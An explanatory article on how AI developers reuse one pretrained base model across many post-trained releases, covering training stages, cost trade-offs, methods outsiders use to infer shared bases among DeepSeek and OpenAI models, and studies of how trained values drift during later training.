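# Safety consequences of reusing one pretrained base model across many generations of post-training

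## How one base model becomes many releases

Companies that build large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often release several successive models built from one base model. The base model is the network after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Further training, collectively called post-training, then turns it into an assistant that answers questions, writes code and declines some requests. A developer who redoes only the post-training can release a new version within months without paying for pretraining again.

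A release with a new name and better scores may share most of its training history with the previous one. It may inherit unwanted habits from the shared parts, as well as values that earlier training instilled. Safety test results for the old version may or may not apply to the new one. How much carries over depends on what the developer reused, and developers publish little about that. Outsiders have inferred more, with varying success. The cleanest experiments use small open models, which may not behave like the largest commercial ones.

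### The stages of training

In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, including web pages, academic papers and computer code. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the correct token slightly more probable. After trillions of predictions, the network is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no settled character. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

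Mid-training continues in much the same way as pretraining, but with less text, chosen more carefully. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its purpose as strengthening particular abilities, such as mathematics, coding and handling long documents, while keeping the general ones. The term is recent, and *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. It has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between the other two, usually longer than post-training and shorter than pretraining. The result is still a base model, which can cause confusion because a developer may call it a "new base" when it is an old network trained further on some months of newer text.

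Post-training turns the base model into the model people use by training it further on a much smaller set of examples and tasks. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers, many of them written by earlier models. Preference training shows it pairs of answers and shifts it towards the better one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks itself, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and code, this is called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

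Exact figures exist for a few open models. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) collects the amounts of text for two of them:

| Stage | SmolLM3 | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8 trillion tokens | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training, including long documents | 3.2 trillion tokens | 150 billion tokens |
| Post-training | 37.5 billion tokens | 45 billion tokens |

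Pretraining used over 200 times as much text as post-training in the first case and about 130 times as much in the second. The differences in time and computing power are smaller. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that its larger model, with 32 billion weights, took about 47 days of pretraining and mid-training and about 9 days of post-training. The nine days include repeated runs to find settings that worked, because the theory of post-training, especially of RL, is less developed.

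### Branching, stacking and the mixed case

Write b for the base model, Pₖ for the developer's k-th post-training run and mₖ for the release that comes out of it. A developer who *branches* starts every run from the base:

mₖ = Pₖ(b)

A developer who *stacks* starts every run from the previous release:

mₖ = Pₖ(mₖ₋₁), with m₀ = b

When releases are stacked, each post-training run starts from the previous release, so the third release is P₃(P₂(P₁(b))), where b is the base model and Pᵢ is the i-th run. The first run's changes to the weights remain unless a later run overwrote them. When releases branch, each run starts from the base model, so the second release inherits none of the first run's changes.

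The Olmo project includes both branching and stacking. Ettinger and colleagues branched from the base model of their reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, by training a separate set of models, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, with RL directly from that base. After releasing Olmo 3 Think, they also stacked more training on it, continuing its best RL run for another 21 days and publishing the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

Much current practice fits neither formula. In the mixed case training restarts from the base, but on text D that the previous model wrote:

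mₖ = Pₖ(b, D(mₖ₋₁))

The old weights are discarded, but the new model learns the old behaviour by imitating examples its predecessor wrote. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a similar method in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). It fine-tuned a set of specialist models from one base checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), trained each with RL in a field such as mathematics or programming, and used the specialists to generate training data for the final model. Models trained on this data scored slightly below the specialists, and further RL closed the gap. The specialists share a base checkpoint with the final model and are not its predecessors, but the final model learns from their outputs in the same way. According to *ACLArena* (2026), Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 also learned from the filtered output of several specialist checkpoints, followed by a light round of RL on safety, needless refusals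 and style.

A single pipeline can mix the patterns further. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to the DeepSeek-V3 base, without example answers. R1-Zero reasoned well but wrote badly and switched between languages. So for R1, the company started with SFT on a few thousand conversational examples, applied RL, selected good answers from the model's own output for another round of SFT, and finished with more RL.

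Commercial developers rarely say which pattern they follow, and even a candid statement can leave it unclear. *Introducing Composer 1.5*, an announcement from the coding-tool maker Cursor, says the company scaled RL "20x further on the same pretrained model". The two releases therefore share a base, but the new run could have started from either that base or the finished Composer 1. Cursor had disclosed even less about Composer 1. The blogger Simon Willison noted that a Cursor researcher, asked directly whether it came from an existing open model, talked about RL instead.

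### Three routes of inheritance

When a trait of one release appears in the next, people say the new model inherited it. "Inherited" can refer to three different processes, and replacing the base model affects each one differently.

Shared weights are the most direct way for a trait to carry over to a new model. The new model starts as a copy of the base model b or the previous release mₖ₋₁, and whatever later training doesn't change persists. If the developer replaces b with a separately pretrained base, no weights carry over, so a trait that existed only in the old weights should disappear.

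Developers also reuse collections of example answers, and a model trained to imitate them picks up the writers' habits whichever base model it started from. Filtering or rewriting the examples should remove such a trait, but switching to a new base model should not.

Reused reward signals and environments (the practice tasks in which RL takes place) can pass on a trait without containing any examples of it. If a scoring rule slightly favours flattery, it pushes every model trained against it towards flattery, including a model on a new base that was never trained on its predecessors' outputs. The trait should therefore return after the base is swapped, though perhaps not at the same strength, because RL can only reinforce behaviour that the starting model sometimes produces.

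A developer can keep much of its post-training recipe when it moves to a new base model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek pretrained a new series of models and then post-trained them with a pipeline that largely mirrored the one for V3.2, with similar RL settings for the specialist models. The main change was in the final stage, where DeepSeek replaced joint RL with a method that trains the model on teacher models' evaluations of its own output.

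A problem in one route can also spread to another. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality favoured answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The company later found many such answers in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, so the reward error had become a data problem too. The shared weights may also have carried some of the habit, but OpenAI's account does not show how much.

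Separate base models usually learn from overlapping text, so two of them may share a trait that neither passed to the other. If a trait persists after the base model is swapped, that does not by itself prove that the trait came from the post-training data or rewards.

Developers can also move post-training between bases as a bundle of weight changes. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) subtracted the base weights of Llama 3.0 8B, an open model from Meta, from those of its post-trained version. They then added the difference to the base of Llama 3.1 8B. Without any further training, that base's score on a test of instruction-following rose from 36.4 to 83.3, above the 80.5 of Meta's own post-trained Llama 3.1. But the method works only between closely related bases. The same researchers tried it with successive checkpoints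 from the pretraining of OLMo 2, an earlier Olmo model. Weight changes learned halfway through mid-training raised the final checkpoint's score on school mathematics from 65.5 to 77.1, while changes learned early in pretraining cut it to 19.6. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) also warns that simple addition may fail when two bases differ in their random starting weights or their data. A new base can therefore be expected to prevent this kind of transfer only if it comes from a separate pretraining run, since the transfer can still work after a round of mid-training on the old network.

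### Why developers reuse a base

The most obvious reason to reuse a base model is that pretraining takes far more compute than post-training. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports 2.664 million GPU hours for pretraining and 5,000 for post-training. DeepSeek could have repeated the post-training more than 500 times with the GPU hours it used for pretraining.

A new base model clearly costs more than the final training run that produces it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, they put the share at 12% and 23% respectively over roughly the following year. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Some of that work supports post-training,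 so the cost of a new base can't be calculated simply by multiplying the cost of its final run by ten. After training a new base, the developer also has to repeat the post-training, as Lin and colleagues point out.

The cost of serving users is still a reasonable argument for replacing bases often. If a developer spent $6 billion a year running its models and GPT-5 accounted for half of that, GPT-5 would cost $250 million a month. A successor that was 40% cheaper to run, because it was smaller or stored its working memory more compactly, would cost $150 million a month, saving $100 million. If the new model added less than $100 million in development costs, it would pay for itself even if it stayed in service for only one month.

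The 40% is based on an estimate that the cost of running a model at a given level of ability falls tenfold a year, or by half every 3.6 months. GPT-5.1 came about three months after GPT-5, which gives a drop of roughly 40%. *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, also describes such costs as falling fast. The tenfold estimate is shaky, though, and the conclusion is sensitive to it. If costs fall only threefold a year, they drop 24% in three months and the saving shrinks to $60 million.

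The sum also leaves out staff time, of which a new base takes a great deal, and the work may split an organisation's attention. There is also a risk of regressions. A commercial model has been tuned at length around one particular network, which the developer kept because it happened to turn out well. A replacement with better average scores can still break things that used to work, with consequences for safety as well as quality.

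The strongest objection to this argument is that lower costs don't necessarily require a new base. Much of the fall in cost at a given level of ability comes from better post-training, which a developer can apply to the base it already has. Newer servers also make old models cheaper to run. Even changing the architecture doesn't always require a new base. For V3.2, DeepSeek took a base checkpoint from an earlier model and continued its pretraining on about 944 billion tokens, changing the attention mechanism so that each token draws on 2,048 selected earlier tokens instead of all of them. Benchmark scores stayed about level, and long texts became much cheaper to process. It is harder to get a smaller network this way, so the argument for new bases still has some force, but much less than the $100 million figure suggests.

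The biggest change has been in how much post-training can improve an old base model. Until recently, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models received about 100 times as much computation in pretraining as in post-training. Around September 2024, new RL methods for reasoning made it possible to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI calls these figures rough, and they vary by benchmark, but the direction is clear. DeepSeek put the post-training budget of V3.2 at more than 10% of the pretraining cost, compared with about 0.2% for V3 a year earlier. Cursor used more computation to post-train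 Composer 1.5 than was used to pretrain its base. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, credits 18 months of OpenAI's progress to post-training on a single base, though this is an outsider's claim.

Few people expected this. Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023) modelled the reuse of old models and found little in it. Let Cₙ be the computation that goes into the n-th model, growing by a factor r each year, and let α be the fraction of earlier effort that reuse preserves. The model's effective computation is then

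Aₙ = Cₙ + αAₙ₋₁

and over many rounds the ratio A/C settles at r/(r − α). With r at 4.2, the trend of the time, even perfect reuse (α = 1) yields a factor of only 1.3. The report concluded that developers would reuse weights for a few rounds at most, if at all. The algebra is fine, but it assumes that each new run dwarfs the last, and with post-training the new run is usually the small one. If it costs a tenth of the pretraining and keeps everything the base learned, the developer gets 1.1 units of effective computation for 0.1 units of new spending, a factor of 11. The report did see why the question would matter for safety: if developers recycled early models again and again, work on those models would have more influence over later ones than anyone had assumed.

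Reuse has limits. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) divided fixed compute budgets between pretraining and RL. At low budgets, the best split gave most of the compute to pretraining, because RL could not make up for a weak base model. The best share for RL grew with the budget. For all but the smallest models, RL mainly raised the chance of a correct answer on the first try. It barely changed the chance of at least one correct answer in sixteen tries, which more pretraining could improve even where more RL did not. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a theoretical paper, is less favourable to RL. It finds that RL's best share rises with the total budget and then falls, while pretraining always keeps the largest share. Both results come from settings far smaller and simpler than a commercial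 model, so they are better evidence of the general trade-off than of the best split for any particular company.

Developers seem to hedge by reusing an existing base model while preparing a new one. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2.5 on the same open checkpoint as Composer 2 while helping to train a much larger model from scratch. Switching to a new base takes more work as post-training grows, because the developer has to redo the post-training. Developers therefore have good reason to reuse their old example answers, scoring rules and practice tasks on the new model, along with any faults in them.

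## Which releases share a base, and how outsiders can tell

A habit can pass from one release to the next through the weights only if both share a base. For some open models, the developer has published which base it used. For most commercial models, outsiders have to infer the base from signs such as which news events a model can describe, and several of these signs are easy to misread.

### Lineages that developers have stated

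DeepSeek's documents are detailed enough to draw a family tree:

| Release | Starting weights | Text added before post-training |
|---|---|---|
| V3, December 2024 | New base | 14.8 trillion tokens |
| R1, January 2025 | V3 base | None |
| V3.1, August 2025 | V3 base | 839 billion tokens |
| V3.2, December 2025 | Base of the last V3.1 version | 946 billion tokens |
| V4-Flash, 2026 | New base | 32 trillion tokens |
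| V4-Pro, 2026 | New base | 33 trillion tokens |

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how R1 reasons, notes that the model's second round of SFT started again from the V3 base. That round used about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. DeepSeek therefore discarded the weight changes from the first rounds of SFT and RL and kept only the answers they had produced. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company also reused some of V3's own SFT data. A habit common to V3 and R1 could therefore have come from the base weights or from the examples, and knowing that the models share a base doesn't show which.

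For V3.1, DeepSeek took the original V3 base and trained it on 630 billion tokens in sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, then on 209 billion in sequences of up to 128,000. V3.2 continued from there, with another 946 billion tokens to adapt the network to its new attention mechanism. These additions total about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 12% of the original pretraining. Yet *DeepSeek-V3.2* calls the result a "new base model" when comparing it with its predecessor.

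The V4 models don't reuse V3's base. V3 has 671 billion weights, while *DeepSeek-V4* gives 284 billion for V4-Flash and 1.6 trillion for V4-Pro. DeepSeek also used a different optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and a different attention design from V3's. It pretrained V4-Flash and V4-Pro separately, so they don't share a base with each other either.

Models that different companies sell under unrelated names can also share a base. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by first continuing its pretraining on text that was mostly code. Most of that training used sequences of 32,000 tokens, and a shorter phase extended them to 256,000. Cursor then did a brief round of SFT on coding tasks before the main RL run. It also tried the recipe on a smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family,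 with three different amounts of continued pretraining, and found that the gains carried over to RL.

### What dated facts reveal

Outsiders can estimate when a closed model's training text ends by asking it about events. The tester collects unpredictable events with exact dates, such as the deaths of moderately famous people, and asks the model for each date with web search switched off. The tester then plots the share of correct answers by the month of the event. Accuracy falls near the end of the training text, but usually gradually, because people keep writing about a death for months or years. Training text that ends in December contains much less about a death in November than about one in January of the same year.

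If two releases have curves of the same shape, with the same odd dips, they were probably trained on the same text, but they may still have different weights.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, applied a finer version of the idea to open models, which show the probability they give to each token. The researchers took 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. For every version they measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds text easy to predict:

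PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model assigned to token xᵢ given the tokens before it. The researchers averaged over the articles, left out the most extreme values and rescaled each model's curve to run from 0 to 1, because raw perplexities aren't comparable between models. The month with the lowest value is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, which may differ from the date its developer gives.

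Three model families, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia, were trained on the same public collection of text, the Pile. All three showed a drop in perplexity around March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile, so the curves correctly dated the data. The models share only this data, but an outsider who had only the curves might conclude that they share a base.

The effective cutoff can also be much earlier than the actual one, so a base pretrained from scratch can look years older than it is. The FalconRW models were trained on web pages gathered up to February 2023, excluding wikipedia.org. Yet they best matched Wikipedia as it stood around January 2020, which they had learned from copies on other sites. Cheng and colleagues found that such gaps generally arise because new web crawls contain many old pages and developers' duplicate filters miss near-copies.

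In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) automated the search for drops in the knowledge of models that outsiders can only question. They used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions from news stories published between 2021 and 2025, and kept the 1,713 that they judged impossible to answer before the news came out, about seven for each week. The same language model graded every answer from 0 to 2. Its grades agreed well with two human graders' scores (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

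An algorithm called PELT then looks for changepoints, the dates at which the average score shifts. With the scores y₁, …, yₙ in date order, the usual version chooses the cuts that minimise

Σ (yₜ − average of its segment)² + β × (number of cuts)

More cuts always let the segment averages fit the scores better, but each cut adds a penalty of β, so the algorithm cuts only where the change is large and lasting.

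Scores for xAI's Grok 4 stayed high until late 2024 and then collapsed, which matches the November 2024 cutoff that xAI gives. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had two changepoints, in February 2023 and December 2024. Its average score was 1.25 before the first, 0.93 between them and 0.05 after the second. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have pretrained the model on text up to early 2023 and then updated it with a more limited selection, which would make Sonnet 4 an updated version of an older base.

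Their other results make this reading look doubtful. Models from Moonshot, Mistral, Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI all have a changepoint on 26 February 2023, one week after Sonnet 4's. Google's Gemma 3 27B and Amazon's Nova Pro also share their second changepoint, 20 May 2024, and have the same average score, 1.11, before the first. There is no reason to think Google and Amazon share a base. A more likely cause is something common to all these models, perhaps a quirk of the question set or a change in what news sites let crawlers collect.

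The test can also make related models look unrelated. V3-0324 and R1-0528 are both updates in DeepSeek's V3 family, but the first has changepoints in September 2023 and July 2024, and the second has only the one in July 2024. Post-training may explain the difference, since V3-0324 declined to answer 40% of the questions and R1-0528 only 18%, and a model gets no credit for declining a question even if it knows the answer. Model size also affects the result. Gemma 3 27B has two changepoints, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B has one, in January 2024, at a point where the 27B model was still doing fairly well.

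Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash might share a base, or just much of their training text. Their knowledge drops off at dates within a week of each other in June 2024, although Google gives 2.5 Flash a cutoff seven months later than 2.0 Flash's. But 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the questions after its last changepoint, so it may know more about late 2024 than its answers show.

### How a refreshed base can pass for a new one

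A release can reuse an old base and still show almost every outward sign of a new one. If a developer pretrains a base on text up to October 2023 and a year later mid-trains it on text up to the middle of 2024, the developer can truthfully announce a later cutoff, and the model will answer questions about early 2024 that its predecessor couldn't. The price, the maximum input length and even the architecture, as with V3.2, may change at the same time.

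Refreshing an old base with newer text can leave a sign of its original cutoff. The original text contains little about the last months before that cutoff, because most of what people would write about them didn't exist yet. If the refresh adds mainly later text about later events, the combined training data still contains little about those months. The model's accuracy on questions about events, plotted by date, then dips near the original cutoff, recovers, and falls again near the new one.

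But the developer can erase the dip by mixing some older text into the refresh, so a missing dip is poor evidence of a new base. Finding a dip is better evidence of an old base, but it isn't proof, because a new network trained on the same two batches of text in the same order would probably have one too.

### OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-6

The firmest evidence about OpenAI's models covers only the standard-sized GPT-4.1. In a 2025 podcast interview, the OpenAI researcher Michelle Pokrass said that this model came from new mid-training and post-training on an older pretrained model. She didn't name the older model, but GPT-4o, released eleven months before GPT-4.1, is the obvious candidate. A shared base would also explain why each of the two models picks up traits from number sequences the other wrote, since this seldom happens between networks with different starting weights.

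The public evidence about the later models comes from outsiders. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote in *TPUv7*, a November 2025 SemiAnalysis article about Google's chips, that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run "that was broadly deployed for a new frontier model since GPT-4o". This is consistent with OpenAI having pretrained GPT-4.5, a much larger model released in early 2025, because GPT-4.5 never became the company's main model. A smaller run might not count as full-scale either, so the claim, read strictly, allows for GPT-5 to have a new base of modest size.

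Six weeks later SemiAnalysis reported, without the earlier qualifications, that the reasoning models o1 and o3 and the whole GPT-5 series used GPT-4o's base. It added that OpenAI had since fixed its problems with pretraining. Dylan Patel was an author of both articles, so they aren't independent.

Epoch AI offers a plausible explanation of why OpenAI would reuse a base, although the explanation doesn't identify which one. After GPT-4.5, OpenAI could have post-trained a model of that size or started a larger pretraining run, but either would have taken too much time or too much computing power for experiments. Instead, it scaled up post-training on a smaller model and had GPT-5 ready by August 2025.

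The best evidence on that point is how accurately the models answer questions about events from different dates. On questions about deaths, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 dips in late 2023 and then recovers for events in the first half of 2024. GPT-4o's knowledge runs out at about the same point as the dip. OpenAI gives its cutoff as October 2023, and Pęzik and colleagues found a single changepoint on 29 October. We would expect this pattern if OpenAI refreshed GPT-4o's base once, for GPT-4.1, and then used the refreshed version for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Together with Pokrass's statement, the pattern makes it probable that these last three models share a base.

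GPT-4o is natively multimodal, meaning that a single network handles text, images and sound, while GPT-5 and its successors are not. This is not strong evidence that their bases differ, because a developer can drop native audio and keep the base, either by no longer training that ability or by removing the parts of the network that serve it. The difference also has little bearing on the narrower claim that GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 share a base, whether or not it is the original GPT-4o's. OpenAI may also have moved later versions of GPT-4o onto the refreshed base without saying so, in which case "GPT-4o's base" would refer to more than one base.

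From GPT-5.2 onwards there is much less agreement:

| Release | Stated knowledge cutoff | Price per million tokens, input / output | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | $1.25 / $10 | Probably an older one, refreshed |
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | $1.75 / $14 | Disputed |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | August 2025 | $1.75 / $14 | Probably the same as GPT-5.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | $2.50 / $15 | Probably the same as GPT-5.2 |
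| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | $5 / $30 | Probably new |

Those who think GPT-5.2 had a new base cite its cutoff, which moved forward by eleven months, its 40% price increase, and the disappearance of the dip in late 2023. By then OpenAI may also have had enough servers with more memory to make a larger model practical, and it would have needed to test any new architecture on a smaller model before training GPT-5.5. None of these points is strong alone, and a thorough refresh could explain both the cutoff and the missing dip.

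On the questions about deaths, GPT-5.2's accuracy was about half that of GPT-5.1. A new base model would explain the drop, but so would post-training that taught the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. In that case, GPT-5.2 should decline to answer far more often, but the numbers of guesses and refusals on the same questions changed too little to account for the drop. This rules out the simplest alternative to a new base, though heavy training on mathematics and code might also damage a model's memory for obscure dates.

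GPT-5.2's curve also dips badly between mid-2024 and mid-2025, even though its stated cutoff is August 2025. Perhaps the mid-training went wrong, or perhaps the model was trained on reports of these deaths but answers as if it were still mid-2024, when those people were alive. Questions about dates can't easily distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one that assumes the wrong current date. GPT-5.4 does better on early 2025 than GPT-5.3-Codex, which suggests that OpenAI redid at least the mid-training between them, even if the base stayed the same.

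SemiAnalysis published its claim about "the GPT-5 series" after GPT-5.2 came out and made no exception for it. Press coverage of GPT-5.5 also implies that GPT-5.2 was not fully retrained. Neither source is precise enough to settle whether GPT-5.2 is a new base or an unusually extensive refresh.

The evidence is better for GPT-5.5. The clearest public statement is in The Next Web's April 2026 article *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*, which describes the model as OpenAI's first complete retraining of a base since GPT-4.5. That description is the outlet's own, not a quotation. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* quotes OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman calling the model "a new class of intelligence", which could describe a new base or a great deal of RL.

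The doubled input price and the later cutoff fit a new, larger base. The knowledge curve fits too, although it seems to end around the close of 2024, eleven months before the official cutoff. The main alternative is that OpenAI took GPT-4.5's base and finally gave it extensive RL. The curve counts against this, because text from the end of 2024 is probably too recent for a model released in early 2025. The eleven-month gap also shows that a stated cutoff can be a poor guide to what a model mostly learned from.

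The same clues are even weaker for the next generation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of research and large investments in pretraining, RL and alignment, and OpenAI set its starting price at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. This evidence is consistent with a new base, but also with much more training on GPT-5.5's base. Prices can also rise for reasons unrelated to the base. GPT-5.4, for example, cost more than GPT-5.2 but also accepted up to about a million input tokens, compared with 400,000 for GPT-5.2.

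### Traces in vocabulary, style and weights

One method that doesn't depend on dates is to compare which "glitch tokens" two models fail to repeat. Before pretraining, a developer fixes the model's vocabulary of tokens by finding strings that are common in a sample of text. A few of those strings are almost absent from the text used for pretraining, so the model never learns what to do with them and may produce something unrelated when a tester asks it to repeat one.

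If two releases fail on the same glitch tokens, that suggests they share a vocabulary and were trained on similar data. But developers often keep a vocabulary when they train a new base, and mid-training can repair a glitch token if the new text contains it. The method is more useful for ruling out a shared base. Changing the vocabulary of an existing base is difficult, so two releases with different vocabularies probably have different bases.

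Style can also hint at ancestry. A tester can have many models write stories or essays, list the words and phrases that each uses far more often than people do, and group the models by how much their lists overlap. But a model can also pick up another model's style by training on its text. DeepSeek says that it trained the V3 base only on web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added synthetic data, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 could therefore sound like a GPT model without sharing any of its weights. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI feeds data from its training programmes back into mid-training, so even a new OpenAI base might have the style of earlier models before post-training begins.

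A more formal test compares the models' answers. The tester gives the same prompts to a suspected parent, a suspected child and several unrelated models, and records how often the child's next token matches each other model's. Suppose that on 1,000 prompts the child agrees with the suspected parent 62% of the time and with the closest unrelated model 48% of the time. The standard error of each figure is about 1.6 percentage points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But a model with a different base that was trained to imitate the suspected parent's answers would also agree with it unusually often, so the result depends on whether the comparison group includes models trained that way.

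Only the weights can answer the question directly. The tester takes the same matrix from both models, writes out its entries as two long lists w and w′, and computes their cosine similarity:

cos(w, w′) = (w · w′) / (‖w‖ ‖w′‖)

Two unrelated random lists of d numbers score close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.0003 for a matrix with ten million entries. Real weights aren't perfectly random, so the tester should check what unrelated models score. A model and its post-trained descendant usually score close to 1, because post-training moves most weights only slightly. Long mid-training lowers the score but should leave it well above the level for unrelated models.

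Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could shuffle the network's internal units, which changes the order of its weights but not its behaviour. A tester can counter this by first matching units that react to the same inputs. If nobody has shuffled the units, finding similar units in the same places is itself evidence of a shared base, because networks with independent random starts are unlikely to line up this way. To measure that evidence, the tester randomly reorders one network's units T times and counts the k reorderings that give at least as much similarity as the real order. The chance of independent networks matching this well is at most about (k + 1)/(T + 1), or 0.001 if none of 999 reorderings does as well.

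Anyone can run this calculation to check which DeepSeek releases share a base, because the weights are public. For GPT, Claude and Gemini, only the developers and those they give access to the weights can run it.

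## Whether trained values survive later rounds of training

In stacking, a developer post-trains the same weights repeatedly. The first run may teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, and later runs may work on coding, mathematics or a friendlier tone. The later runs can unintentionally change how the model handles dangerous requests, which researchers call drift. Branching limits drift, but even a single post-training run has several stages, and a long stretch of RL on code may come after the safety examples.

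Most of the evidence on drift comes from open models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, which academic researchers put through one or two extra rounds of training. Google and Anthropic have published a few results on their own models.

### How researchers measure drift

Researchers can't read values directly from a model's weights, so they ask successive checkpoints a fixed set of questions and score the answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and climate change. They kept questions that call for a judgement, such as whether a country should stop all immigration, and left out questions of fact, such as the current rate of immigration. Each checkpoint answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. Two of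 the researchers checked 100 of these classifications by hand and found 92% agreement.

A model's value on a topic T is the average of those estimates over all questions and answers:

v(T) = (share supporting, share neutral, share opposing)

The drift magnitude of a stance s is the change in its share between two checkpoints:

M = vₛ(T) after − vₛ(T) before

Drift time measures how early in training the change happens:

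drift time = (steps until the share comes close to its highest or lowest point) / (all steps in that phase)

"Close" means within the 95% confidence interval around that extreme. If 50% of a model's answers support immigration before training and 65% do afterwards, the drift magnitude is 0.15. If training took 1,000 steps and the share came close to its peak after 90 of them, the drift time is 0.09.

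Averaging over a topic can hide changes in opinion. If a model becomes more favourable towards refugees and less favourable towards guest workers by the same amount, its score on immigration stays the same. The measure also covers only opinions. Other researchers use the same method with different material, and count how often a model refuses harmful requests, takes risks with software tools or resorts to blackmail in a fictional scenario.

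### How much the first examples settle

Bhatia and colleagues applied SFT to four base models with 3 to 8 billion weights, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3. They trained each model separately on two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that a language model generated.

The stances changed quickly. When the smaller Llama model was trained on WildChat, the neutral share of its answers on immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of only 0.09. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, the neutral share changed by only 0.01, but the supporting share rose by 0.15. Neither dataset was built to teach political opinions, but 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive, so each model moved towards the most common stance in its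 training data. The neutrality in WildChat probably comes from GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers and tended to avoid taking sides. If so, the Llama model acquired this tendency through data alone, since the two models share no weights.

Next, the researchers gave these models preference training on two widely used collections of answer pairs, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and compared three methods. PPO trains a separate reward model on the pairs, then uses RL to raise the reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. DPO skips the reward model and directly makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as its reference. SimPO drops the frozen copy and largely stops changing the model once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin.

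In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, SFT changed models' values more than preference training did, but preference training had more effect than the "minimal to no value drift" they conclude it caused. After training on UltraFeedback, support for immigration had risen by 0.11 with PPO, 0.02 with DPO and 0.18 with SimPO. On climate change, SimPO raised support by 0.27. These shifts are smaller than the 0.38 from SFT on WildChat, but SimPO's effect on immigration was larger than the 0.15 from SFT on Alpaca, a shift the researchers count as evidence that SFT sets values.

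They attribute the small shifts to the preferred and rejected answers in ordinary datasets, which mostly differ in style and length and take much the same stance. To test this, they had a larger model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When they used DPO with the supporting answers as the preferred ones, the drift magnitude for support for immigration was 0.53. With the labels reversed, DPO moved the model only partway towards opposition, a stance it had rarely taken after SFT.

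The explanation fits DPO well, since its shift rose from 0.02 on ordinary pairs to 0.53 on contrasting ones. It fits PPO and SimPO less well. On the contrasting pairs, PPO produced no shift and SimPO produced a shift of 0.15, both slightly less than on UltraFeedback. The penalty for moving away from the starting model may explain PPO's result, since the researchers got larger shifts when they weakened the penalty.

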